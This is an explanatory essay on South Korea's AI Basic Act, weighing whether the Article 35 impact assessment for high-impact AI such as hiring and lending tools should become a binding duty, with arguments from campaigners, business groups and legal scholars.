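# Should South Korea make impact assessments mandatory for high-impact AI?

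## What the Act asks of companies

South Korea's AI Basic Act (formally a framework act on developing AI and laying a basis for trust in it) is a general statute that supports the country's AI industry and sets rules for companies that offer certain kinds of AI. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, merging 19 earlier bills, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The law firm Shin & Kim described it at the time as the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the European Union's. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) administers it.

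Under Article 35 of the Act, companies must endeavour to carry out an impact assessment before they offer a product or service that uses AI. The assessment examines how the AI may affect people's fundamental rights. Companies have to make an effort to do one, but they are not strictly obliged to complete it. Human-rights groups and the National Human Rights Commission of Korea, a state body whose recommendations do not bind the government, want stronger safeguards, while business groups want lighter and clearer duties.

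More of the Act is about promoting industry than regulating it. The current text has 17 articles on developing AI technology and industry and ten on ethics and trustworthiness (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Of those ten, only Articles 31 to 36 place duties on companies. The Ministry of Science and ICT, announcing the bill's passage in *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), grouped its contents under new governing bodies, support for industry (research, training data, data centres) and a basis for trust in high-impact and generative AI. Yang Seung-yeop, in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), interprets the Act as combining the European model's focus on fundamental rights with the American model's focus on industry, with more emphasis on industry. Unlike the EU's law, the Act bans no type of AI outright.

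### High-impact AI

Articles 33 to 35 deal with high-impact AI. Article 2(4), which CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) gives in English, defines this as an AI system that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and that operates in one of the following areas:

- energy supply
- the production of drinking water
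- the provision of health care
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests
- hiring, loan screening and other judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and duties
- transport vehicles, facilities and systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility for a service or the collection of charges
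- the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school

The government can add areas by presidential decree.

Under the Enforcement Decree, the presidential decree that fills in the details of the Act, the science ministry decides whether a system is high-impact by considering both whether it operates in a listed area and, if so, how serious the risk is. To judge seriousness, the ministry considers the effect on life, safety and fundamental rights, how grave and frequent that effect is, and factors specific to the field. The areas are broad and seriousness is a matter of judgment, so companies depend a good deal on the ministry's guidance about which systems count as high-impact. Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on standards and examples for high-impact artificial intelligence* dates the adoption of that guidance to 29 January 2026, a week after the Act took effect.

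### Articles 33, 34 and 35

The duties fall on "AI business operators". The term covers developers that provide AI and businesses that use others' AI to offer products or services.

Under Article 33, an operator must check in advance whether its AI is high-impact. If it is unsure, it may ask the science minister to confirm. The minister has 30 days to reply and may extend that once by up to 30 more. An operator that disagrees has ten days to request a review, which the minister must complete within 30 days with advice from an expert committee. The Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, explains that asking is optional, and that a company that concludes for itself that its AI is high-impact can go straight to carrying out the duties that follow.

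Those duties are in Article 34. An operator that offers high-impact AI must:

- draw up and run a plan for managing risk
- explain, as far as is technically possible, the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline
- draw up and run a plan for protecting users
- have people supervise the system
- keep documents that show what it has done

The national AI committee can add further measures. The decree requires operators to post the main points, except trade secrets, at their premises or on their website, along with the name and contact details of whoever supervises the system. It also requires them to keep the supporting records for five years. If a business builds on another company's AI and has not substantially changed what the system does, it counts as having met the duties on risk, explanation and user protection to the extent that its supplier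 has met them.

Under Article 34, operators "must carry out" the measures (이행하여야 한다), but under Article 35(1) they "must endeavour to assess" the effect on people's fundamental rights (평가하기 위하여 노력하여야 한다), so the assessment itself is not an obligation. The science ministry repeats this wording in its impact assessment guideline, *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), which it released on the day the Act came into force. English-language summaries can make the assessment look mandatory. Shin & Kim put Article 35 in a table of "obligations", although the entry itself reads "must endeavor", and Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* classes the ministry's guideline as a "design requirement".

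Articles 34 and 35 overlap more in substance than their wording suggests. For the purposes of Article 34, the Ministry of Science and ICT defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights, so an operator already has to manage risks to rights. One of the self-check questions in the ministry's guideline is whether the operator considers an impact assessment procedure when it manages risk. But the guideline is not binding, and Article 34 does not require an operator to record in writing, before launch, which people its product may affect and which of their rights are at stake.

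### What a duty to endeavour amounts to

The ministry calls the Article 35 duty a *noryeok uimu*, or duty of effort. On its ordinary wording, such a duty requires an operator to seriously try to assess its product, but not to finish the assessment. How much effort is enough remains unclear, because neither Article 35 nor the ministry's impact assessment guideline sets a minimum. In one passage of the guideline, the ministry softens the duty further and only "recommends" that operators make this effort.

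Companies face no direct penalty for ignoring the Article 35 duty on impact assessments. According to Shin & Kim, the Act allows administrative fines of up to 30 million won for three failures: not telling users in advance that a product runs on AI, not appointing a domestic representative where a foreign company needs one, and not obeying a stop or corrective order after an investigation. The minister can investigate suspected breaches of the rules on transparency, on the safety of large-scale AI systems and on the Article 34 measures. Article 35 is not among the grounds for fines or investigation. An operator that breaches Article 34 pays a fine only if it then disobeys the minister's order.

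A rejected applicant or an injured patient might still cite the lack of an assessment in a claim for damages. But none of the Act's article titles mentions compensation, and it is unclear how much weight a court would give to the breach of a duty of effort.

The fines are also on hold for now, because the science ministry has promised a grace period of at least one year from 22 January 2026. As of late October 2026, the ministry had not yet issued some of its notices, the ministerial rules that rank below the decree and supply further detail. The decree leaves any remaining matters about impact assessments to such a notice, and Article 34(2) allows the minister to specify the Article 34 measures by notice and recommend that operators follow them. The end of the grace period will make Articles 31 and 34 more pressing for companies, but it will not change their position under Article 35, because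 that article carries no fine.

### What an assessment contains

An operator is free not to make an assessment, but if it makes one the decree fixes what goes in. Article 28 of the decree, which the ministry quotes in its draft form in the impact assessment guideline, requires seven things:

1. the individuals or groups whose life, safety or fundamental rights the product may affect
2. the kinds of fundamental right at stake
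3. the nature and extent of the social and economic effects on those rights
4. how people use the AI
5. the indicators, quantitative or qualitative, and the method of reaching a result
6. measures to prevent or reduce the risk and to make good any loss
7. the findings and, where something needs to improve, a plan for doing it

The ministry turns this list into a procedure. The company first describes the product, its purpose and the choices open to users, such as refusing or contesting a result. It then breaks the system into stages (collecting data, analysing it, deciding, taking feedback) and writes scenarios of how each could harm someone, including fairly unlikely ones. The ministry wants scenarios tied to the setting because the same technique can pose different risks in different places. An error in pattern recognition can kill a patient when the system watches for danger signs in intensive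 care, but when the technique is used in a chatbot that answers patients' questions, the main worry is a leak of sensitive data. For each scenario, the company names the rights involved and rates the effect by scale, duration and likelihood, alongside its existing safeguards. The last stage, in which the company acts on the findings, is voluntary.

The operator may carry out the assessment itself or commission a third party. It may draw on work done for other purposes, such as an EU fundamental rights impact assessment or an assessment under the international standard ISO/IEC 42005. The Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state research body, offers advice and intends to provide sample reports. Operators should complete the assessment before launch. The ministry lets them judge whether products already on the market when the Act took effect need one. It also recommends a new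 assessment after any major change in a product's core functions or in the people it affects.

Companies do not have to disclose the results of an impact assessment to anyone outside the company. The ministry encourages operators to publish them, and it describes keeping the documents as voluntary too. Its procedure has no step for filing an assessment with the ministry, whereas Article 32 requires providers of large-scale AI systems to submit the results of their safety measures to the minister. Regulators, journalists and applicants therefore have no register showing how many companies have assessed their high-impact AI, or how well.

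### The procurement preference

Article 35(2) gives companies an incentive to carry out impact assessments. When national or local government or public institutions intend to use a product or service with high-impact AI, they must give priority consideration to those that have undergone an assessment. This duty does not apply to private hospitals, banks or employers.

The Korean text of Article 35 obliges public buyers only to consider assessed products first (우선적으로 고려하여야 한다). Shin & Kim overstate this duty when they write in their English summary that "priority must be given" to such products. On the Korean wording, a city can consider an assessed product and still choose an unassessed rival without breaking the law. Article 35 itself sets no quota, price advantage or extra points in a tender. The preference also doesn't depend on the assessment's findings, so a vendor that found serious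 risks in its own product qualifies on the same terms as one that found none. The main check is that a state body may ask to see the results, which is why the ministry advises companies to keep their records. It is disputed whether these provisions give vendors enough reason to assess their products.

A second preference, easily confused with this one, took effect on 21 July 2026 under amendments that the National Assembly passed on 30 December 2025. Article 16(3) requires state bodies to give priority consideration to AI products and services in general when they buy goods or commission services. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) summarises the draft decree that the science ministry published in May 2026. Under that draft, a product qualifies if the industry's statutory association confirms that it uses AI technology, or if the ministry designates it by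 notice.

| | Article 35(2) | Article 16(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must give priority consideration | State bodies | State bodies |
| To what | High-impact AI products that have undergone an impact assessment | AI products and services in general |
| What the vendor has to show | That it made an assessment | That the product applies AI, or that the ministry has designated it |
| In force since | 22 January 2026 | 21 July 2026 |

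The newer scheme favours products that use AI, regardless of their effect on rights. A public body choosing between ordinary software and a high-impact AI product has a statutory reason to prefer the AI product, even if nobody has assessed it. An assessment gives a product an advantage only over other high-impact AI products. Shin & Kim expect the association's confirmation to become a key requirement in public purchasing and advise suppliers to obtain it in good time.

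### A hiring tool, step by step

Suppose a vendor sells software that reads applications, scores each candidate and ranks them for an employer.

The vendor must first check, under Article 33, whether the tool is high-impact. Hiring is a listed area, so the answer depends on how serious the risk is. If the score decides who gets the job, the tool is fairly clearly high-impact. If a recruiter reviews every ranking and makes the decision, the vendor has some grounds to argue that it is not. The vendor can take this sort of doubt to the ministry but does not have to.

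If the tool is high-impact, Article 31 requires the vendor to tell its users in advance that the product runs on AI. The ministry interprets the user to be the employer. The applicants are affected persons, and Article 31 gives them no right to the notice.

The Article 34 measures are compulsory too. The Ministry of Science and ICT illustrates them with an imaginary product called AI-Career, which handles hiring from CV screening to the final choice. Its maker has a risk committee under the chief executive, discloses that 65 per cent of its training data comes from men, and lets both applicants and client companies ask for an explanation or a fresh review. The ministry's sample method for rating risk can underrate new products. It scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and adds them. Large-scale structural discrimination scores 5 for severity, but a harm with no recorded cases scores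 1 for likelihood, and a total of 6 counts as "low risk". A new hiring tool capable of such discrimination could therefore be rated low risk until somebody documented a case.

Article 35 requires the vendor only to endeavour to carry out an impact assessment. If it did one, it could follow the sample in the ministry's impact assessment guideline, which covers the ministry's other imaginary product, Smart Hiring. Smart Hiring collects candidates' CVs, interview results and public social media posts and produces a score and a report for the employer. The sample assessment rates the effect on equality and on the freedom to choose an occupation as high in scale, long-term and of medium likelihood, since biased data could keep whole groups out of work. It rates the effect on privacy as medium. It rates the effect on the right to know as minor, on the ground that a private company's hiring decisions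 generally fall outside that right's direct protection. The safeguards include removing sex, region, race, religion and educational background from the criteria and having a human recruiter confirm the result.

After completing the assessment, the vendor could do nothing further with it. If it bids for a city government contract, the city must give its tool priority consideration over high-impact rivals that haven't been assessed, and may ask to read the assessment. If it sells only to private employers, the Act provides no penalty for skipping the assessment or reward for doing it.

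## The case for making the assessment a duty

### Who has asked for a binding assessment

Calls for an impact assessment predate the AI Basic Act. In 2020 the Human Rights Commission told the National Assembly that a bill to promote the AI industry needed human rights provisions, because AI could lead to discrimination and surveillance, as Park Cheol-eung reported in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*. In 2023 it called specifically for a human rights impact assessment.

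The idea came partly from the Institute for Digital Rights, a research and campaign group. Its executive director, Jang Yeo-kyung, explained how in *'영향받는 자'의 권리*, a January 2026 interview with Kim Seong-yi. In December 2020 a start-up released Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and it soon produced slurs against minorities. The institute complained to the Commission, which rejected the complaint because Iruda was not human. The institute then pressed the Commission to take a position on AI, and suggested applying to AI the kind of impact assessment that the Commission already knew from public institutions.

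The clearest demand for a legal duty came on 31 October 2024 from four groups: the digital committee of Minbyun (Lawyers for a Democratic Society), the Institute for Digital Rights, the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, and the watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. In *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), a joint opinion on 11 AI bills then before the Assembly, they cited the Commission's recommendation and wrote that businesses using high-risk AI, at the very least, should have to carry out an impact assessment. They also wanted penalties for operators that neglected their duties, arguing that companies would otherwise feel no pressure to comply.

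On 30 April 2025, before the presidential election, the same four organisations and 26 others issued *시민사회, 21대 대통령선거 디지털·AI 시대 민주주의 정책 요구* (2025). This time they asked for a mandatory human rights impact assessment when public bodies procure AI, and wanted the Commission to help design and run it. They also asked that large online platforms be required to carry out advance assessments. They did not ask for the same duty on companies that sell hiring or lending software to private clients.

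In other statements, these groups demand stronger safeguards in general. In November 2025 Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network and former director of Jinbonet, criticised the Act for banning nothing, as Sangeun Lee (2025) reported in *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation*. A month later the Commission gave its opinion on the draft Enforcement Decree. Fifteen groups, including Minbyun's digital committee and the other organisations named here, summarised that opinion on 29 December 2025 in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*.

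By their account, the Commission made eight points, and three of them bear on assessments:

- Operators' duties should include protection for affected persons such as job applicants, patients and people applying for loans.
- Operators should check the system's intended purpose when they assess it and should assess it again before any significant change in what it does. Public bodies should have a legal basis for requesting the documents.
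- Human rights experts should take part in carrying out assessments and writing the guidelines.

The summary contains no request to make the assessment compulsory. That is weak evidence of the Commission's view, because only the National Assembly, not a decree, can turn a statutory duty of effort into an obligation. The Commission has favoured binding duties in other areas. In August 2026 it urged the Assembly to pass a law requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights and environmental risks, according to *인권위 "기업 인권실사법, 공급망 사각지대 없애야"* (Edaily, 2026).

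### Support among lawmakers

Lawmakers have supported the idea less than campaigners have. When the four groups reviewed 11 bills in October 2024, they singled out one for including an impact assessment, Lee Hoon-ki's bill on the development and safety of AI (no. 2203960). Like Article 35, the bill only asked operators to try to carry out an assessment and left its content to a decree. The groups welcomed the clause but regretted both limits.

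Hwang Hee's AI responsibility bill (no. 2203235) came closer to an obligation. It would have required developers of high-risk AI to assess whether their systems posed a serious danger to life or physical safety. The duty did not cover fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that discriminated without injuring anyone could have passed the assessment. Hwang also proposed rights to an explanation and to object, which the groups praised. But the bill gave these rights to "users", which may have left out people who are subject to an AI system's decisions but don't use it themselves.

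Jang counts the final Act as a partial success. Campaigners had asked for a human rights impact assessment during the previous Assembly, whose AI bill lapsed when its term ended in May 2024. In the new Assembly they got the assessment into the law, called simply an "impact assessment", along with a definition of the affected person, but they did not succeed in making the assessment mandatory.

There has also been little sign since then of a push to make the assessment mandatory. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 and described none of them as doing so. One, from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party, would classify AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact, so Article 35 would cover more systems but be no stricter.

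### The argument in five premises

The campaigners' case for a duty rests on five claims:

1. High-impact AI can violate people's rights in ways they cannot see or easily prove.
2. An assessment made beforehand finds harms that later remedies miss.
3. Companies will not make enough assessments voluntarily.
4. The procurement preference reaches only companies that sell to the state.
5. The Act's other duties protect users and leave out affected persons.

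If all five hold, current law leaves a gap that a mandatory assessment could help fill. Whether the benefit would justify the cost to business is a separate question.

### Harm that people cannot see or prove

In the best-documented Korean case, the Ministry of Justice planned an AI system that would recognise travellers' faces and movements in airport immigration areas and track behaviour it classed as suspicious. Campaigners got the project stopped. Jang told the Heinrich Böll Stiftung in *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)* that contractors had by then trained their systems on about 170 million immigration records, including facial images and nationalities.

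The campaigners filed a constitutional complaint and went to the data protection authority, a mediation body and the state auditors. To have standing, the complainants had to show that their own data was in the training set, but the state refused to confirm whether it was. The Constitutional Court dismissed the case in 2026 on the ground that the project had ended and no violation was continuing. Jang's institute was a party to the dispute, so its account is not neutral, but it describes a real difficulty, which is that the body the complainants were challenging held the evidence they needed.

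It is less clear that a binding Article 35 would have helped. The contractors used the data while developing the system, but operators make an Article 35 assessment before they offer a product. That may be too late to prevent this kind of harm. Immigration control is also not a listed area in its own right, and the four groups had complained in 2024 that most of the bills left it out. The system might have qualified as AI that public bodies use to make decisions about people, but a lawyer could dispute that.

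Hiring fits the Act better, though there is less evidence. Jang says that when rejected applicants ask a public institution why they were rejected, it answers that the software came from another company and gave them a B. Jang doesn't name the institution or the product.

Korea's existing right to information leaves gaps in protection for people who cannot see a harm, although an opponent could argue that it is enough. Yang points out that Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act gives people rights over automated decisions. But the article covers only fully automated decisions, so it may not apply if a recruiter signs off a ranking. Jang describes the same problem in Europe, where ride-hailing drivers challenged the scores and jobs that algorithms had given them. Where the decision was not fully automated, the courts applied a weaker provision with no duty to explain. A right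 to an explanation also helps only people who suspect that something went wrong, and an applicant who never learns that software ranked the candidates has no reason to ask for one.

### What an assessment finds beforehand

Jang argues for acting early because the law of damages requires victims to prove that the company caused the harm, which is very hard when nobody outside the company can inspect the model. Human rights standards for business therefore moved towards prevention, under which companies are expected to identify the people they might harm before anyone is harmed.

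The Iruda case shows how slow it can be to rely on penalties and lawsuits after the harm is done. The developer had trained the chatbot on private messages from about 600,000 people without proper permission. The data protection authority penalised it in April 2021, but a court did not award damages to the victims until August 2025, more than four years after the launch. According to Jang, when the authority asked how many of these people were under 14, the company said it did not know because it kept no such record. If the company had been required to record whose rights its product affected, it would at least have had to consider whether children were among them. However, a companion chatbot like Iruda would probably not count as high-impact AI today, so the case supports assessment in general more than a stricter Article 35.

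Two doubts remain. A company assessing its own product has reasons not to look hard, and it need not act on the findings. Some harms also appear only in use. Jang gives the example of call centres, where AI can push staff to work at the machine's pace, which nobody would discover from the training data or the algorithm. Campaigners can answer that an assessment need not catch everything to be worth making, and that operators could repeat it when the product changes. That is reasonable, but neither Jang nor the groups' statements give a Korean example of an assessment that found a harm which later remedies had missed, so for now the premise rests on how assessments ought to work.

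### Whether companies will assess voluntarily

The science ministry's support desk figures do not show how many impact assessments companies have made. Jo Byeo-ri (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* that the desk had received 461 online enquiries from companies about the Act by September 2026, 212 of them about the duty to tell people about AI. The Act sets up no register of assessments, so the ministry may not know the number either.

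Campaigners base their case for a mandatory assessment on experience with voluntary standards. Jang says companies treated international norms on business and human rights as largely symbolic until European countries began to write them into law. The Korean government planned to extend related requirements to all listed companies by 2025, but the next administration retreated from the plan.

Yet Jang also provides the best counterexample. At the Commission's request, the finance ministry added "human rights management" to the criteria by which it grades public enterprises each year. The enterprises began to carry out assessments, though no law required them to. Pressure short of a legal duty can evidently work when someone with power over an organisation checks the result. Article 35 has no such check for a company that sells to private clients, so the example supports opponents of a duty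 less than it first appears to.

It is also early to call the voluntary approach a failure. The Act has been in force for less than a year, and the state has assigned few staff to the work. At the National Information Society Agency, which works on high-impact AI for the government, all eight staff assigned to the subject also have other duties, and the agency's plan allots about 30 per cent of their work to it. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reported these figures from a parliamentary audit on 15 October 2026 in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직*. Kim Sun-min, the lawmaker who obtained them, asked for a dedicated team. If few companies have carried out assessments, lack of help may be part of the reason, and a legal duty alone would not provide that help.

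Still, waiting will not produce better evidence unless somebody starts counting how many companies make assessments. Even a lawmaker who wants to give the voluntary approach more time has a reason to require companies to report whether they have made one.

### The limits of procurement

The preference in Article 35(2) applies only to purchases by the state, but how much that matters is disputed. A vendor that assesses its hiring tool to win a city contract will probably sell the same tool to private firms, whose applicants then benefit too. Public bodies are also the main buyers in some of the listed areas, such as the assessment of school pupils and decisions on public services.

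The preference in public contracts only gives an incentive to vendors that bid for them. A lender that uses its own scoring system to offer loans gains nothing from it, and even a vendor that does bid may find the preference too weak to justify doing an assessment.

The 30 groups' proposal of April 2025 would make the assessment compulsory in public procurement, where the Act now gives only a weak preference to AI that has been assessed. This would protect people who deal with the state, who often cannot go elsewhere. But it would do little for the private-sector applicants and borrowers on whom this premise depends.

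### Users and affected persons

Jang calls the treatment of users the Act's biggest problem. In Jang's example, a global firm builds a general AI model, a Korean firm such as KT adapts it, and a hospital buys the result. The ministry places legal duties on the first two but treats the hospital as a user, so the hospital has no duty under the Act to the patient, whose place in the queue for surgery may depend on the system. Sangeun Lee writes that employers that use AI in hiring and banks that use it to assess loans are also users, so they do not have to explain their use of AI.

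The lawyer Lee Keun-woo (2026) notes in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* that a car-parts maker that screens applicants with AI enters the hiring area, because the area depends on how a company uses AI, not on its industry. But using AI in a listed area does not by itself make a company an operator. Lee's colleague Lee Kwang-wook (2026) explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that internal use, such as summarising documents, is not enough. A bank that offers customers an automated loan service looks more like an operator than an employer that ranks its own applicants does.

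This gap is the strongest reason for an assessment centred on affected persons, since Article 35 is the only provision in the Act that directly calls on an operator to consider their rights. But if the Assembly only replaced "must endeavour to assess" with "must assess", the duty would fall on the vendor, and the hospital or employer would remain exempt. The vendor would have to consider patients and applicants in general, but nobody would have to examine how a particular hospital uses the system. In 2024, the four groups asked for a duty on businesses that use high-risk AI, which would go further than making the Article 35 assessment mandatory.

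### Whether Article 34 already does the work

Opponents of a new duty can accept much of this and still object that Article 34 covers it, since operators must already manage risks to fundamental rights. A careful company will have other records too. Lee Keun-woo advises companies to keep written reasons even when they conclude that their AI is not high-impact. Opponents can therefore argue that a mandatory assessment would add a second document about the same risks.

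The objection is strong for a careful company, which will have done most of the work anyway. It is weaker for a company that does the minimum, because Article 34 doesn't require a record of the people and rights at stake. The rule that lets a business rely on its supplier's compliance weakens the requirements further, because the supplier may never have considered the setting in which the business offers the product.

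The science ministry could close part of this gap without changing Article 35 by asking operators to name affected groups and rights in their Article 34 risk plans. But it could only recommend this, and a company could decline. The main argument for a separate duty is therefore that every operator would have to make a record, and that argument holds only if somebody can read the record.

### Who should take part

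Jang argues that an obligation alone would not be enough. Citing European research, Jang says human rights impact assessments work when affected people give their views and see the company respond to the problems they raise. The 30 groups made a related demand that employers consult unions or other worker representatives before introducing AI in the workplace. Consultation is easier to arrange with employees than with job applicants, who have no organisation and may not yet know that they will apply. A vendor would have to find someone to speak for applicants, and neither Jang nor the groups explain how.

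Jang also objects to the science ministry's control of the process. Operators carry out the assessments, but the ministry writes the guidelines, holds the budget and staff, and assigns the supporting work to its own agencies. Jang says this leaves out the state's Human Rights Commission. In Jang's view, the ministry knows about security and technical safety, but its draft rules dealt with privacy and discrimination and neglected the right to health and rights at work. The decree's list of what an assessment should contain is broader than this criticism suggests, because it includes the kinds of fundamental rights at stake without excluding any. Even so, operators that follow the ministry's examples will tend to look for the rights in those examples.

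In 2024 the Commission published its own tool for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, with 72 questions in four stages: planning, analysis, improvement and remedy, and disclosure and review. The tool includes disclosure in its last stage, whereas publication is voluntary under the ministry's procedure. The Act gives the tool no official role, and an operator can satisfy Article 35 without using it. In its opinion of December 2025, the Commission asked for less than Jang. It wanted human rights experts to take part in assessments and in drafting the guidelines. Those experts could speak about applicants and patients, but the applicants and patients would not take part themselves.

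## The case against making the assessment a duty

Business groups have criticised the AI Basic Act since the Assembly passed it, but few of their complaints are about the impact assessment. Most concern labels on AI-generated content, safety rules for large-scale systems, how duties are divided between companies, or the ministry's powers of investigation. Opponents of a mandatory assessment can still draw four objections from these wider complaints: cost, overlap with other rules, uncertainty about which companies the Act covers, and timing.

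### What business groups say about the assessment itself

Two trade bodies that commented on the draft Enforcement Decree in 2025 accept self-assessment in some form. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), a Washington-based group whose members include Amazon and Google, would keep the draft's list of what an assessment must contain. It wanted deployers, the businesses that put an AI system to use, to take the main responsibility, with developers making reasonable efforts to supply technical information. It also asked that deployers be able to rely on an equivalent assessment done under an international standard, which the ministry's guideline now largely allows.

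CCIA's first request would shift work from AI developers to their customers, which suits many of its members. The request also has a practical basis, because a hospital or employer knows far better than a developer whom the system will affect. CCIA did not discuss whether the assessment should be mandatory.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents software companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and Workday, which sells recruitment software. In *BSA Recommendations on AI Basic Act Draft Subordinate Legislation and Guidelines* (2025), it asked the ministry not to require third-party certification. BSA argued that outside auditors would see trade secrets and personal data, that international standards for AI auditors were still unfinished, and that there were few qualified auditors. It also expected extra cost and delay. It preferred rigorous self-assessment and testing by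 independent teams inside the company.

These are objections to certification, which Article 30 of the Act covers separately. An operator may carry out an Article 35 assessment itself, so it is close to what BSA prefers. BSA asked the ministry to align its test of "significant impact" for large-scale AI systems with the criteria for the Article 35 assessment.

In its second opinion, from December 2025, BSA asked the government to suspend Articles 31 to 36 altogether, including the impact assessment in Article 35. It argued that a grace period on fines would still leave companies open to investigations and corrective orders. That is a fair point about Article 34 but does not apply to Article 35.

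The Korea Internet Corporations Association, whose members include Naver and Kakao, came closer to opposing the assessment. Its research institute published a paper on 31 December 2024, five days after the Act passed. According to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*, the institute argued that procedures such as advance evaluation of impacts, risk assessment and certification placed excessive administrative and financial burdens on companies and slowed product launches. The association described the evaluation as a requirement, although Article 35 only asks companies to make an effort to carry it out. Its objection therefore applies more strongly to a mandatory assessment than to the present law.

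### Cost

BSA and CCIA do not estimate how much money or staff time an assessment would take. Neither does Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who criticises the Act at length in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026).

The available figures measure readiness for the AI Basic Act. Startup Alliance, which supports start-ups, surveyed 101 AI start-ups and published the results on 3 December 2025. Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"* reported that 98 per cent had no system for responding to the Act. A month later, Asia Business Daily's *Industry Says "Still Not Ready"* cited a survey of 101 AI companies, apparently the same one, in which only 2 per cent said they were prepared.

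Those two descriptions differ slightly in meaning. A five-person company might read the rules, conclude that its product is not high-impact and reasonably set up no system. The survey also covered the whole Act and took place before the ministry had finished the decree or the guidelines. It is good evidence that start-ups had little time to prepare, but it provides almost no information about how much work an impact assessment would take.

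Start-ups have continued to raise the subject. Money Today's *From AI to entrepreneurial second chances... 12 startup issues* (2026) reported in September that Startup Alliance had included AI regulation in a booklet of issues for the Assembly's annual audit of the government.

Even without figures, small firms can be expected to bear more of the burden, because much of the assessment work is the same whether a product has ten customers or ten thousand, and so takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Park adds that companies which resell other firms' AI are often start-ups. Under the ministry's reading of the Act, the assessment falls to them even when they have not changed the system and have less bargaining power than the customers who will use it.

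Supporters of a duty can answer part of this objection. The state's advice and sample reports should help, and the Assembly could let resellers rely on the developer's assessment, as they already can for some Article 34 measures. But a small company would still bear the cost of assessing its own product.

The total cost also depends on how many products count as high-impact, and for now the number seems to be small. Park writes that the ministry's guideline leaves out most systems in which a person makes the final decision. In hiring, it covers only fully automated systems. The ministry said in January 2026 that little besides highly automated self-driving cars qualified at the time. If so, a mandatory assessment would cost industry little overall but protect few people. Campaigners who want it to cover ordinary hiring software would have to widen the scope, which would raise the cost.

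### Whether the government has costed it

It is unclear whether the government has ever estimated the cost of a mandatory assessment. Park, BSA and CCIA cite no official figure. Korea's lawmaking process allowed the Assembly to pass the Act without a cost estimate.

Both the government and members of the Assembly can introduce bills, but only government bills have to go through advance public notice and a regulatory impact assessment, the government's estimate of what a proposed rule will cost and achieve. Park says ministries often pass their bills to lawmakers to avoid these steps, and cites an OECD report in which government bills accounted for only 6 per cent of Korea's primary laws.

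The science ministry had one of its agencies draft a text for the AI Basic Act, lawmakers introduced the bills, and a committee of the Assembly merged them. Because lawmakers introduced the bills, nobody was required to estimate the cost of Article 35 before the vote. The ministry may have analysed the decree afterwards, but that analysis would probably have covered the voluntary version of the assessment.

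The same question will come up if the Assembly amends Article 35. The ministry has set up a task force to revise the Act. The government will have to estimate the amendment's effects if it submits the bill, but the estimate will again be optional if a lawmaker does.

### Overlap and rules for every sector

Companies in regulated industries already answer to authorities that know their products. The ministry has accepted that this can lead to duplication. Under the decree, digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships are exempt from some or all of the Article 34 measures if they comply with the relevant sector laws. Park's list of exemptions does not include hiring or lending.

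Those exemptions apply only to Article 34. If the Assembly made Article 35 binding and changed nothing else, a maker of medical devices could be exempt from the Article 34 measures and still have to carry out an impact assessment. Some of the assessment would duplicate work already done for the device's approval, but not all of it, because an authority that approves a device as safe may never check whether it serves some groups of patients worse than others.

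Privacy law overlaps with the Act most in fully automated hiring, which both the Personal Information Protection Act and the ministry's guideline on high-impact AI cover. The privacy rights help an applicant only after a decision, so they do not replace an assessment. But privacy compliance and the assessment could share much of their paperwork, and a company should not have to write it twice.

Besides duplication, Park objects to the Act being a horizontal law, one that applies the same duties to many different uses of AI. Park argues that the harms AI causes differ from field to field and are hard to separate from the older harms in each field, so a single set of duties will fit many uses badly.

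Explanation is one of Park's examples. Someone refused a loan needs to know the criteria behind the decision. For a safety system, the useful information is the safety standard, the testing protocol and the incident record. The right form of human oversight also depends on the use. In hiring, a person should take part in each decision, and the employer is the one who can arrange that. In a safety-critical system, a person should monitor the AI and be able to step in during an emergency, which the developer has to make possible. Park reports warning the ministry in 2021, when it asked for advice on the European Commission's proposed AI law, that copying the European model would apply fairness standards to safety-critical uses and safety requirements to uses that mainly affect rights.

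This criticism is strong against Article 34, which requires the same measures in every listed area. It is weaker against Article 35, because the operator has to work out for itself which people and rights its product affects. An assessment of a hiring tool should therefore differ considerably from one of a triage system. The criticism still has some force for systems such as AI that controls a drinking-water plant, where the main question is whether the water is safe and a separate study of fundamental rights may add little.

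Park would prefer the ministry to set general guidelines while other ministries amend the laws for their own sectors. One weakness, which Park partly concedes, is that Korean ministries coordinate poorly. If one ministry does nothing, its sector has no rule. An authority checks medical devices before sale, but recruitment software has no obvious equivalent, so the people campaigners worry about most could wait longest for rules.

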